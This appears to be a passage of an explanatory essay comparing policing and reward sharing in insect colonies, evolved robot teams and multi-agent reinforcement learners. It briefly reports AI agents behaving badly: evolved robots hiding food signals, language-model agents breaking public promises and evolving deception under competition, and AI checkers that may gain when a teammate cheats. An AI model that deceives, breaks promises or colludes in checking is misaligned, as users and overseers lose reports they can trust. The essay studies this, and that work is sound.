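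Across the ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species with higher relatedness, the opposite of what voluntary restraint would produce. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, this reversed, and workers laid less where they were more closely related. So kinship promotes restraint, but policing has a much larger effect where it operates.

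The table also suggests that policing has to be nearly perfect to deter laying. In the four species where it was at least 98% effective, laying was at least four times rarer with a queen than without one. In the other six, having a queen cut laying by about half at best, and in three of them it didn't noticeably reduce laying. This is only suggestive, because losing a queen changes a colony in other ways too. For instance, a queenless honeybee colony will die, so its workers lose less by neglecting their work.

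*When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) calls this restraint in response to policing "acquiescence". The police usually destroy a worker's eggs but leave her alone. Over many generations, natural selection favors workers that don't waste effort on eggs that won't survive, so individual workers need not learn that laying is futile.

Large groups do not seem to make it harder to limit worker reproduction. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* compares 221 ant species and finds that workers are less able to reproduce in species with larger colonies. Among the 60 species with data on mating, the number of mates a queen had made no detectable difference. Large colonies seem to favor the loss of workers' ability to reproduce, and that loss seems to favor larger colonies in turn.

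### Frank's model of mutual policing

A member that polices bears the burden itself while the whole group benefits, so policing is also open to free-riding. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, modeled when policing can evolve despite this problem.

Each member has two traits. One is z, how hard it competes for a larger share of the group's resources, and the other is a, how much it invests in policing. With ā and z̄ as the group averages, a member's fitness is

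(1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā) × z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā) × z̄].

The first factor is the vigor a member has left after policing and competing, where c and d set how much each reduces it. The second is the member's share of the resources. Policing ensures that a fraction ā is divided fairly, and members compete for the rest. The third is the group's success, which falls with the amount of competition that policing fails to block.

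Suppose competing carries no direct penalty, so d = 0. Without policing, competition settles at z = 1 − r, where r is a member's relatedness to its whole group, including itself. The group's success is then r. For ten unrelated members, r is 0.1, so the group loses 90% of its possible success to competition.

Policing can spread from zero if

r < 1 − c.

Policing spreads more easily where relatedness, r, is low. An individual that puts a small amount of effort a into policing loses a fraction ca of its fitness. This raises the group's average policing by ra, which saves ra(1 − r) of the group's potential. Since the group was achieving only a fraction r of that potential, its success grows by a fraction a(1 − r), which exceeds the individual's loss if 1 − r > c. In a group with low relatedness, each member's policing raises the average less, but the proportional gain is larger because there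 is more waste to recover. Policing can spread at any c below 0.7 when r = 0.3, but c has to be below 0.1 when r = 0.9, because members already restrain themselves.

The result depends heavily on how destructive competition is in the model. A group of 100 unrelated members without policing achieves 1% of its potential, so one member that polices fully almost doubles the group's success. Its groupmates get the same benefit without policing and do even better, but the policing trait can still spread because most of its competitors live in groups with no police. If free-riding instead reduced the output of a team of 100 by only 20%, one member that prevented a hundredth of that loss would raise output by 0.25%. It would gain only if policing reduced its own success by less than that.

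Policing also doesn't make members less competitive when competing uses none of their own time or resources, because it reduces the harm to the group along with the competitor's gain. When competing does use a member's time or resources, effective policing means the member spends them for no gain, so it does better to hold back. Egg-laying is an example, since it takes a worker's time and food.

Frank notes in the 2003 paper that honeybee policing, unlike policing in the model, can evolve just because it shifts reproduction from workers to the queen, even if the colony as a whole gains nothing. Frank (1996) extended the model to members of unequal strength and found that small differences in strength can decide who polices. Stronger members do most of the policing because it burdens them relatively less.

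### How workers get past the police

Honeybee workers judge eggs largely by chemical cues, which other workers can imitate. In rare "anarchistic" lineages, workers reproduce even though the colony has a queen. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes how these workers make more of a queen pheromone and lay eggs carrying high levels of queen-like chemicals, which presumably help the eggs escape policing. This is deception as well as free-riding, because the false signal leads other workers to raise the cheat's sons.

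According to the same study, this may be harder for common wasps because one hormone appears to control both a worker's fertility and the queen-like marking on her eggs. A worker that marked her eggs like a queen's would probably also carry queen-like chemicals on her own body, which could give her away. But selection could eventually separate the two traits.

Workers of two Asian honeybee species evade policing by laying eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen, where workers no longer destroy them. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own queen, who does much of the policing in their colonies.

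The most damaging case is the Cape honeybee of southern South Africa. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, more than 99% of the eggs its reproducing workers lay develop into females without fertilization, compared with under 1% in other honeybees. A Cape worker therefore produces near-copies of herself that can also lay eggs, while an ordinary laying worker produces only sons, which neither work nor lay eggs.

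Cape honeybee workers enter colonies of a neighboring subspecies, develop queen-like pheromones and lay eggs that the host workers don't destroy. The hosts raise more parasites, the host queen is lost, and the parasites gradually take over until the colony dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that these parasites have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990. All the parasites in the host's range descend from a single worker, and the lineage has spread over about 275,000 square kilometers.

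The parasitic lineage would die with its host colony if it stayed there, but its members move to new hosts first. Migrants undermined cooperation in a similar way in Traulsen and Nowak's model. The parasites are also very closely related to one another, which helps them cheat at their hosts' expense.

### Conditions for effective policing

Police must be able to tell an offence from normal behavior. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, tested this in a carpenter ant whose queens mate once. In colonies of more than 1,000 workers, no worker-laid eggs survived 24 hours. In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90% survived, although relatedness was the same. Efficiency alone would suggest stricter policing in small colonies, since losing a worker's labor hurts them most. But young queens' eggs are chemically indistinguishable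 from workers' eggs, so strict police might eat the queen's own brood. Workers in small colonies also don't seem to lay, perhaps because they would lose too much by it, so there may be little to police.

Workers can also largely stop policing worker-laid eggs after long exposure to them. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports experiments on the same ant species in which researchers kept groups of workers with worker-laid eggs. At the start, 4% of newly introduced worker-laid eggs survived a day with these groups. By the ninth week, 76.7% did, compared with 24% in groups that had lived with queen-laid eggs.

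Enforcement also has to use few of the group's resources. A honeybee worker usually eats an illicit egg within a day, before the colony has put much into raising it, and recovers some of the food. The fines in Clean Up, by contrast, destroy 44 points each. Honeybee workers also control larvae's food, which lets them limit queens to about 0.01% of larvae. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, workers can't intervene this early, because the larvae grow up in sealed cells that all hold the same provisions. Up to 20% become queens, about what Ratnieks and Wenseleers predict for larvae free to choose. The workers kill the surplus queens, but only after the colony has used resources to raise them.

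Finally, those who police should gain little from the offence. In a colony with a queen that mated only once, a worker is more closely related to a sister's son than to the brother who would replace him if she destroyed his egg, and most such species studied so far show no policing. AI agents that check one another's work may have the same problem if the checker benefits when a teammate cheats.

Policing can also spread when it harms the colony, if the enforcer gains enough from it. A queen is related by 0.5 to her own sons but only 0.25 to her workers' sons. Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017), in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, found that a gene that makes queens suppress their workers' laying can spread however many mates the queen has. If the gene raises the queen's share of the colony's males from half to all, it can spread even if it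 cuts the colony's output by as much as 14%.

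## Robot colonies that evolve honest or deceptive signals

Anarchistic honeybees use false chemical signals to get their eggs past policing workers. Biologists can't rerun the evolution of bees under different conditions to see when such deception is favored, but they can run such experiments with simulated robots. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of robots that could signal to one another with light. They varied how related colony members were and whether selection acted on single robots or whole colonies.

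### The arena and the robots

Ten robots started at random positions in an arena three meters square, with a food source toward one corner and a poison source toward the opposite corner. Both gave off red light that robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was gray for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each colony had ten trials of one minute.

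Each robot could also light up a blue ring that the others could see with their all-round cameras. The blue light had no built-in meaning, and robots lost no points for using it. But only eight robots could fit around the food, and robots sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Two of its ten inputs registered contact with food or poison and then faded over a few seconds, and the other eight measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. All ten inputs fed directly into three outputs, two for the speeds of the robot's tracks and one for switching the blue light on or off. The robot's genome encoded the strengths of the 30 connections, which were random at first. Each condition had 20 separate runs, in which a population of 100 colonies evolved for 500 generations. The robots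 evolved in a physics simulation, but real robots running the evolved controllers behaved the same way.

### Four combinations of grouping and selection

Under individual selection, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became the parents of the next generation, whichever colonies they came from. Under colony selection, the parents were all the robots in the best 20 colonies, including any that had done badly themselves. The researchers then built each new colony from either ten identical robots (a relatedness of 1) or ten robots assigned at random (a relatedness of 0), so the unrelated colonies were completely remixed every generation.

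The researchers also evolved control colonies whose blue lights did not work. The last column of the table compares foraging scores with those of the controls, using figures from Mitri (2009), *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*.

| Colony members | Selection acts on | Signals that evolved | Effect of the lights on foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Honest, marking food or poison | +14.1% |
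| Identical | Individuals | Honest, but rarely marking poison reliably | +16.7% |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Honest, but rarely marking poison reliably | +7.1% |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Light mostly away from the food | −4.7% |

Floreano and colleagues classified the signals by subtracting how often robots lit up near the poison from how often they lit up near the food. They tested the response by putting a robot half a meter from a lit one and checking whether it moved closer.

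Two signaling codes evolved in the identical colonies under colony selection. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up mainly near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Colonies that marked the food scored about 30% higher than those that marked the poison, probably because a feeding robot can keep signaling and its light stays visible when the crowd hides the food's red glow.

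Shared interests made the signals honest, but they didn't ensure that the colony found the best code. None of the poison-marking runs switched to the better code in the last 200 generations. If the signal had changed before the response did, robots would have driven their colony-mates away from the food. A few runs switched in the other two honest conditions, where robots at the poison lit up only 18% and 24% of the time, compared with 82% in the poison-marking runs, so switching would have disrupted communication less.

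Colony selection did not always produce good foragers. With the lights disabled, unrelated colonies under colony selection scored lowest of the four conditions. Colony selection removed the advantage of withholding information, but it was poor at selecting the best individual robots, because a poor robot in a good colony left offspring while a good robot in a poor colony left none.

### Was it deception or concealment?

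Unrelated robots under individual selection emitted blue light mostly when they were far from the food. Floreano and colleagues called this a deceptive strategy for reducing competition at the food. But in 17 of the 20 runs, robots still tended to approach blue light, which is odd if the light was misleading them.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked for the reason. They first made robots emit blue light at random. As the robots got better at finding food, they crowded around it, so there was more blue light there even though no robot was deliberately marking the food. After generation 9, the robots reliably approached blue light.

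The researchers then let the use of the light evolve. To measure how well it indicated the food, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light in each, and recorded the share of time p that the food was in the quarter of each rank. The information in the light is

1 − H/ln 4, where H = −Σ p ln p.

The information is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the brightness ranking always gives its direction. It peaked in generation 16 at 0.12, the value that would result if the food was in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. By generation 46 it had fallen sharply, and after generation 52 robots lit up much less near the food than near the poison.

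The light always carried some information about where the food was. As it became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up at the food attracted fewer competitors, and selection against lighting up there weakened. In the last ten generations, 62% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11% did so more than half the time. In another test, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but the light was no less informative, because more robots were gathering there.

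Mitri's thesis concludes that the robots concealed what they knew but "did not evolve to deceive each other", although National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* presented this result as deception. I find the thesis's conclusion mostly convincing, because the light still gave some indication of where the food was, and robots slightly attracted to it scored at least as well as those that ignored it. A robot is free-riding on information rather than lying when it follows other robots' lights to the food and then keeps its own light off.

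But the thesis also describes deceptive signals as ones that leave receivers worse off than if they had not perceived them, and colonies with working lights did do worse than colonies without. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots that reacted most strongly to blue light, in either direction. These robots scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for the best responders. By my arithmetic, they would lower the population's average by only about 2%, roughly half of the 4.7% loss. Lights near the poison may have caused some of the rest by misleading other robots, although the experiments did not test this directly.

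### Why identical genes or colony selection is enough

Among unrelated robots under individual selection, a robot that lights up at the food only lowers its own chance of being copied, so selection favors turning the light off. In a colony of identical robots, the same light raises the average score if it helps the other nine more than it hurts the signaler. Even individual selection then favors signaling, as Muir's remark about cages of clones implies.

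Colony selection has a similar effect even when the robots are unrelated, because outperforming its colony-mates doesn't give a robot a breeding advantage. A misleading signal is therefore advantageous only if it raises the group's total, as under a pure team reward. In the Price equation, identical genomes remove the variation within a colony, while colony selection leaves that variation in place but does not act on it.

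The reason for hiding the food was also quite specific to this arena. Individual selection compared each robot with all 999 others, so harming its nine colony-mates barely improved a robot's rank. Hiding the food helped a robot by making its own place there more secure. If there had been room for all ten robots at the food, they would probably have had much less reason to hide it, even if they were unrelated and selected individually.

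Intermediate relatedness helps too. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested five levels of relatedness under individual selection, using groups of eight robots with room for six at the food. For example, they produced a relatedness of 0.75 by grouping seven identical robots with one different robot. Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose. Foraging improved up to 0.75, with no detectable gain beyond that. When robots could not see blue light, relatedness did not significantly affect foraging, which suggests that it improved foraging by changing the signals.

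In the same experiment, populations that signaled more often foraged better when group members were identical (a correlation of 0.88) but worse when they were unrelated (−0.49). Counting the messages that members exchange would therefore be a poor way to check whether they are helping one another.

### Uniform and mixed teams on three tasks

Colony selection and identical genomes both protected honest signaling, but they aren't equally good ways to build a team. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared the same four combinations on tasks without signaling. Teams of ten small robots pushed tokens into a target area. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large token took at least two robots. Uniform teams had ten identical genomes, and mixed teams had ten different ones.

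In the first task, the arena held only small tokens, each worth a point to the robot that delivered it. Mixed teams under individual selection did best, mainly because they tested 1,000 genomes per generation while the uniform teams tested 100. When Waibel and colleagues removed this difference, the advantage disappeared. Mixed teams under team selection did worst either way because good genomes could be stuck in bad teams, as in the unrelated robot colonies.

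The second task had only large tokens, each earning one point for every member of the team, whether or not it had helped. Uniform teams now did best, scoring up to 70% higher than mixed teams. Part of the problem for mixed teams was credit assignment, since a robot that did nothing earned as much as one that pushed. Rewarding only the robots that did the work made individual selection more effective, but mixed teams still scored lower than uniform ones. Coordination may also have been harder for them, because each robot had to work with nine different partners that changed every generation.

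The third task combined both kinds of token and produced a social dilemma. Two robots that delivered a large token together earned ten points for the team, but each received only one point. Each could instead earn a point by delivering a small token alone, while still sharing in the points from any large tokens that others delivered. Mixed teams under individual selection collected most of the small tokens and few of the large ones. The other three combinations collected a higher proportion of the large tokens.

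Waibel and colleagues then showed that the reward rule could cause this failure. For 300 generations, they gave five points to each of the two robots that moved a large token, and mixed teams under individual selection came to favor large tokens. They then gave one point to each of the team's ten members instead. A large token was still worth ten points to the team, but by generation 500 the robots favored small tokens and the team's total score had fallen. Sharing the rewards of joint work reduced cooperation because robots still kept the full reward for work they did alone, and selection still acted on individuals. Cooperation did not collapse completely, probably because the simple controllers could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of token.

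Uniform teams did equally well under individual and team selection in all three tasks. Waibel and colleagues recommend them as a safe choice when designers don't know how much cooperation a task needs, provided that the task doesn't reward specialization. They did not test tasks that reward specialization, or teams with intermediate relatedness. They advise against mixed teams under team selection for the kinds of task they studied. That advice is about how well evolution finds good behavior, though, and such teams did favor the large tokens in the third task.

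### Limits of the robot experiments

The robots in the signaling experiments had very few ways to deceive. They could signal only by turning a light on or off, and their controllers couldn't recognize individuals, remember who had misled them or plan several steps ahead. A more capable agent might mislead only when the gain is large and detection is unlikely. It might also learn to ignore or punish liars, so greater ability could make deception either more or less common.

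The experiments also did not test honesty toward outsiders, because robots from different colonies never met. Neither identical genomes nor colony selection favors honesty toward a rival colony. If misleading a rival raised the colony's score, the same selection that made signals honest within the colony would favor deceiving the rival. The Cape honeybee parasites, for example, are closely related to one another and deceive their hosts.

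### Costless messages between learning agents

Similar effects appear in agents that learn by trial and error instead of evolving. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, which each agent valued differently and privately. The agents could exchange strings of symbols with no prior meaning. These messages were what economists call cheap talk, because sending them carried no penalty and they were not binding. Self-interested agents received only the value of their own items, while prosocial agents each received the combined value of both agents' items, a pure team reward.

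Prosocial pairs achieved 95% of the best possible joint value without communicating and 99% with the symbols. Self-interested pairs achieved 77% without communicating and 75% with the symbols, so the messages did not help them. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, which suggests that opposed interests prevented a useful language from forming. These pairs achieved 87% when they could also see each other's proposals, which became binding if accepted.

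This roughly fits the standard theory of cheap talk, which predicts that messages become vaguer as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge (*Language-Action Decoupling*, 2026). Cao and colleagues suspected that their agents also failed because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a partner who had misled them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise lists reputation and repeated interaction among the things that can make cheap talk credible.

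Agents built on language models share a language, so conflicting interests are more likely to lead to false statements than to meaningless symbols. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises out of self-interest. *Language-Action Decoupling* cites an experiment in which such agents also evolved deceptive behavior under competitive selection in a game.

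## Reinforcement learners paid partly by their own result and partly by the team's

In the negotiation experiments, each agent received either its own reward or the pair's combined reward. Developers can also mix the two. OpenAI Five's developers started training with a low "team spirit", the weight given to the team's reward, and raised it toward 1. Later experiments used reinforcement learners, which try actions and come to repeat the ones that led to higher reward, and measured how much reward these agents have to share before they cooperate. In some games, agents did better with partial sharing than with full sharing.

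### Dilemmas that unfold over time

An agent in the public goods game makes a single choice to contribute or hold back, whereas agents in a sequential social dilemma act over hundreds or thousands of steps and must learn how to cooperate. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set three conditions for such a dilemma in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. First, agents do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Second, a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors. Third, an agent gains by defecting either when few others cooperate ("fear") or when many do ("greed").

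Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, meets these conditions. In the version Hughes and colleagues used, each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow, so nobody can score until somebody cleans. The reward for cleaning comes later and goes mostly to others. To confirm that this is a dilemma, they took away some agents' ability to clean and trained the rest with a small group reward. As long as enough others cleaned, an agent earned more by staying in the orchard.

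Cleaning is also hard to discover. In a seven-player version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that tries cleaning alone sees no benefit, even if it is rewarded for everyone's apples.

### How much reward do agents have to share?

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this in nine games. They used reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others.

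Each setting has a ratio, the weight on one teammate's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own. With seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means each agent keeps 25% of its reward and gives 12.5% to each of the other six.

The researchers trained agents at ratios of 0 (own reward only), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (fully shared reward). They then picked the smallest ratio whose average reward per episode was at least 95% of the best ratio's.

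| Game | What agents choose between | Return, own reward only | Smallest sufficient ratio | Return at that ratio | Return, common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | Mining iron alone or gold together | 446 | 0.25 | 727 | 726 |
| Coins | Taking or leaving the other player's coins | 39 | 0.5 | 162 | 164 |
| Clean Up | Picking apples or cleaning the river | 0 | 0.5 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | Eating mushrooms that reward the eater or the others | 232 | 0.5 | 415 | 398 |
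| Prisoner's Dilemma | Collecting tokens for defecting or cooperating | 144 | 0.5 | 260 | 227 |
| Harvest, closed rooms | Stripping apple patches or letting them regrow | 71 | 0.75 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms that need two guards | Same | 69 | 0.75 | 328 | 342 |
| Harvest, open field | Same | 67 | 1 | 420 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | Keeping tokens or giving them away | 105 | 1 | 505 | 505 |

Group size doesn't explain these differences. Clean Up and the three Harvest games all had seven agents, but their ratios run from 0.5 to 1.

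In Coins, the payoffs do explain the result. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Taking such a coin is therefore worth 1 − 2w to the taker, while leaving it for the other player to collect is worth w. Leaving it is better if w is above 1/3, which fits the finding that a ratio of 0.25 was too low and 0.5 was enough.

Gift Refinement fits less well. A token triples when an agent gives it away, so by the same arithmetic giving it away should earn an agent more than keeping it at any ratio above 1/3. But agents earned only 299 at a ratio of 0.5 and 342 at 0.75, compared with 505 under a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to free-ride is especially strong in this game. Slow learning seems at least as likely an explanation, because a noisy learner will detect a large difference in reward sooner than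 a small one, and giving away a token is worth only 0.5 more than keeping it at a ratio of 0.5, compared with 2 more under a common reward.

In Clean Up, by contrast, agents with a common reward earned 46% less than agents at a ratio of 0.5, even though a common reward gives no incentive to free-ride. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, they earned 13% less. Guo and colleagues attribute the Clean Up result to credit assignment, because an agent that keeps part of its own reward can more easily learn which of its actions produced reward. Changing how agents learn, without changing the reward, can also help. A method that trains on information from all the agents did well in Clean Up, although its training was less stable in general.

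Running all the agents on one shared neural network did not help them cooperate. Results were essentially the same when each agent had its own network. In the robot colonies, by contrast, identical genomes were enough to make signals honest. Sharing a network did not have the same effect because reinforcement learning still adjusts each action according to the reward of the agent that took it, regardless of what the action did for the others.

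### Telling weak incentives from slow learning

Willis and colleagues (2025) used a harder test to measure how much sharing was required. They first trained agents only on their own rewards, so the agents learned to be selfish, and then raised the amount of sharing step by step. If even these agents switched to cooperation, selfish behavior was probably no longer stable.

In the first stage, Willis and colleagues added agents one at a time to a Harvest game, in which a patch of apples never regrows once an agent takes the last one. Groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. An agent that takes the last apple keeps all of it, but its share of the later loss shrinks as the group grows.

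Harvest then had a sharp threshold. Seven agents collected 295 apples when each kept 33% of its reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. Clean Up improved more gradually and peaked when each agent kept 25%. Keeping 29% in Harvest corresponds to a ratio of 0.4, and keeping 25% in Clean Up to a ratio of 0.5. The Clean Up ratio agrees with *SocialJax*, but the Harvest ratio is far below the 1 that *SocialJax* reports for the open field. The maps differ, and a ratio of 0.75 only narrowly failed the 95% rule, so it is uncertain whether Harvest requires a fully common reward.

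Willis and colleagues also trained new agents that had only played alone. In both games, these agents did best at the measured threshold, slightly better than under a full team reward. They also learned to cooperate with somewhat less sharing than the threshold, but more slowly.

A third game turned out not to be a dilemma. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 split among all five. A green mushroom gives the eater only 0.4 at first, but each mushroom eaten makes more of the same color grow, and teammates later eat those green mushrooms too, so green is the better choice even for a selfish agent. Agents that started in the full five-player game ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that started alone, where a green mushroom is worth 2 to the eater, learned to eat green ones and kept doing so as others joined. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the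 total. The red-eaters had failed to connect eating green mushrooms with the later rewards, but someone watching them would have diagnosed free-riding and raised the team share.

### Sharing with the right teammates

Reward exchange treats all teammates alike, which wastes reward if an agent's work affects only some of them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) therefore allow any pattern of transfers in which each agent's shares add up to its whole reward. They require cooperation to be every agent's best choice whatever the others do, and under that condition they maximize the smallest share that any agent keeps of its own reward. They call this maximum the general self-interest level.

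Take three players in a ring. Each can defect and gain 1 for itself, or cooperate and give 3 to the next player.

With equal exchange, each player keeps s and gives (1 − s)/2 to each of the other two. Defecting is worth s to the player. Cooperating is worth 3 × (1 − s)/2, its share of what the next player receives. Cooperation is at least as good if

3(1 − s)/2 ≥ s, or s ≤ 3/5.

Now let each player give only to the one who can help it. It keeps g and passes 1 − g to the player behind it. Cooperating is then worth 3(1 − g), so the condition becomes

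3(1 − g) ≥ g, or g ≤ 3/4.

If each player gives part of its reward only to its helper, it can keep 75% in a ring of any size. With equal exchange, the most that each of n players can keep is 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 60% for three players, 25% for ten and 3% for 100.

This advantage disappears if each player helps everyone equally, because there is no particular helper to reward. In the intermediate case, where players affect near neighbors more than distant ones, each can still keep about 43% in a very large group.

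For a team of AI agents that work in sequence, this suggests giving each agent a stake in the result of the agent that uses its output, instead of a small stake in everyone's. That should also make learning easier, because fewer teammates add noise to each reward. But the designer has to know who depends on whom, and the general method for calculating the best transfers becomes slow as groups grow. It took about 86 seconds for 17 players on a laptop, and the time roughly tripled with each additional player.

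### Small teams inside a larger population

Another way to limit sharing is to divide a population into teams. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six Cleanup agents as one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two or six individuals. Teammates split their apples equally. The individuals did worst. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than the single team of six, even though all interests were aligned in the single team.

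The difference came from how the agents divided the work. In the team of six, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples. In the smaller teams, two cleaned and four picked, which kept the river clean enough and brought in more apples.

With three pairs, this division of labor requires one pair to free-ride. Two pairs each supplied a cleaner, while both members of the third picked apples. The team reward stopped agents from free-riding on their own teammates but not on other teams. Rewards were less equal than with two teams of three.

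Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then let agents divide their attention among three results. They used three pairs again and defined each agent's reward as

ψ × own reward + φ × pair's average + ω × average of all six,

where the three weights add up to 1. They tried all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2 and ran each eight times. These are four of them, with the behavior from a typical run:

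| Weight on self | Weight on pair | Weight on all six | Mean reward | Division of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230 | Four cleaners, two pickers |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 306 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 250 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |

Fully aligned agents lost reward by cleaning too much. The two extra cleaners would have increased everyone's reward, including their own, by picking apples instead, but they already received a sixth of every apple and didn't learn to switch. They did learn to switch when their own apples had a weight of 0.2. In the last row, the weight on an agent's own apples was high enough to bring back free-riding, and one agent that should have cleaned kept leaving to pick apples.

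In the second row, the ratio of a teammate's reward to the agent's own is 0.4. The best ratio for this game was therefore 0.4 or 0.5 in three sets of experiments that used different software. None of them tested finer steps, and nothing suggests that the same ratio would suit other tasks.

Radke and colleagues also found cooperation where incentives don't predict it. They had 30 agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. A cooperator pays c and its partner gains b. Cooperating with a teammate brings the agent (b − c)/2 in their analysis, and cooperating with a stranger costs it c. If the partner is a teammate with probability ν, always cooperating pays if

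ν(b − c)/2 > (1 − ν)c, or ν > 2c/(b + c).

With c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold is 1/3. There were five teams of six agents, and a partner was a teammate only a fifth of the time, which is below the threshold. The agents could see which team a partner belonged to, so they could have cooperated only with teammates. They did this when b = 2, but when b = 5 they learned to cooperate with everyone.

In the credo paper, Radke and colleagues suggest that a shared reward varies less from round to round and that success with teammates reinforces cooperation in general. If so, these agents cooperated with strangers partly because they had not learned that defecting would earn them more reward. Better learners might discover this, so their cooperation is less secure than it would be if the reward itself favored cooperating.

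### Why larger teams are harder to learn in

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proves one result in favor of adding teammates and one against.

Teammates can help an agent learn tasks that bring no direct reward. In a small test game, visiting one location switches on a reward that agents collect at another. A lone agent gets nothing for visiting the switch and must learn that the later reward depended on that visit. If a teammate is already waiting at the reward, the agent that visits the switch immediately receives half the reward. Single agents achieved 25% of the best possible score, and pairs achieved 67%, close to the limit set by the game's randomness. Larger teams fell further short of their own best possible scores.

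Under the other theorem, a team's average reward carries less information about what its members did as the team grows, falling to zero. Part of this drop comes from dividing by the team's size, which a developer could avoid by rewarding the total. But noise from teammates would still drown out each member's effect, as it did in the public goods game.

The theorem doesn't give the size at which a team becomes too large. In Cleanup, reward per agent was highest in teams of two or four. The two cleaners in a team of four worked on different parts of the river, but two of the three cleaners in a team of six mostly cleaned the same stretch. In a foraging game that required both food and water, teams of two to four did best. A lone agent earned nothing, which must have been a failure to learn, since it had nobody to free-ride on.

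The decline in Cleanup may overstate the learning problem because the researchers kept the same river and orchard for every team size, so larger teams also had fewer apples per agent. Their comparison of six agents in different groupings avoids this and is better evidence that a common reward can cover too many agents.

### Penalizing inequality instead

In *SocialJax*, a common reward produced cooperation in Clean Up, though it was far from the best option. Agents with a common reward earned 970, while agents with individual rewards earned nothing. Given this result, it now looks too strong to call simply optimizing the group's reward ineffective because of lazy agents, as Hughes and colleagues did.

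Their alternative leaves each agent its own reward and subtracts penalties for unequal results:

own reward − a × average amount by which others are ahead − b × average amount by which the agent is ahead.

In Cleanup, a penalty for being ahead increased cooperation, because a free-rider with many apples lost reward immediately instead of much later, when the river filled up. This worked only when enough agents had the penalty. A penalty for being behind did not help in Cleanup but worked well in Harvest, where agents that fell behind fined those that took too much. It helped there even when only one agent in five had it, similar to how a few policing workers can restrain a colony.

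### Dividing a fixed output

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 why equal sharing often fails in human teams. In his model, a team divides all of its output among its members, and each member chooses how hard to work and bears the burden of their own effort. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output can make full effort an equilibrium, assuming that output and the burden on each member change smoothly with effort.

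The group does best if each member works until one more unit of effort adds only as much to x as it costs. A member acting for itself stops when that unit adds only as much to its own share as it costs. The two stopping points match only if each member's share rises by 1 whenever x rises by 1. But the shares together can rise by only 1, so at most one member can have the right incentive.

Suppose output is the sum of four members' efforts, and an effort of e costs the member e²/2. The group does best when each member's effort is 1, which produces 4 in total and leaves 2 after costs. If the members split the output equally, each gains a quarter of what it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1/4. Together they then produce 1 and keep 0.875 after costs.

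Holmström's remedy is an outsider who breaks the link between output and pay, for instance by paying the team nothing if it misses a target. Rewards in training are only numbers, so the developer can take this role without having to fund them, and can give each of the four agents the full score of 4. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, every hero received the full 5 points for a win, whereas the five heroes split the reward for an individual achievement when team spirit was 1.

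The theorem doesn't apply to Cleanup, even when agents split every apple equally, because they also share the cost of cleaning. That cost is the apples the cleaner doesn't pick, which would have gone into the shared total. The problem arises only if some cost stays private.

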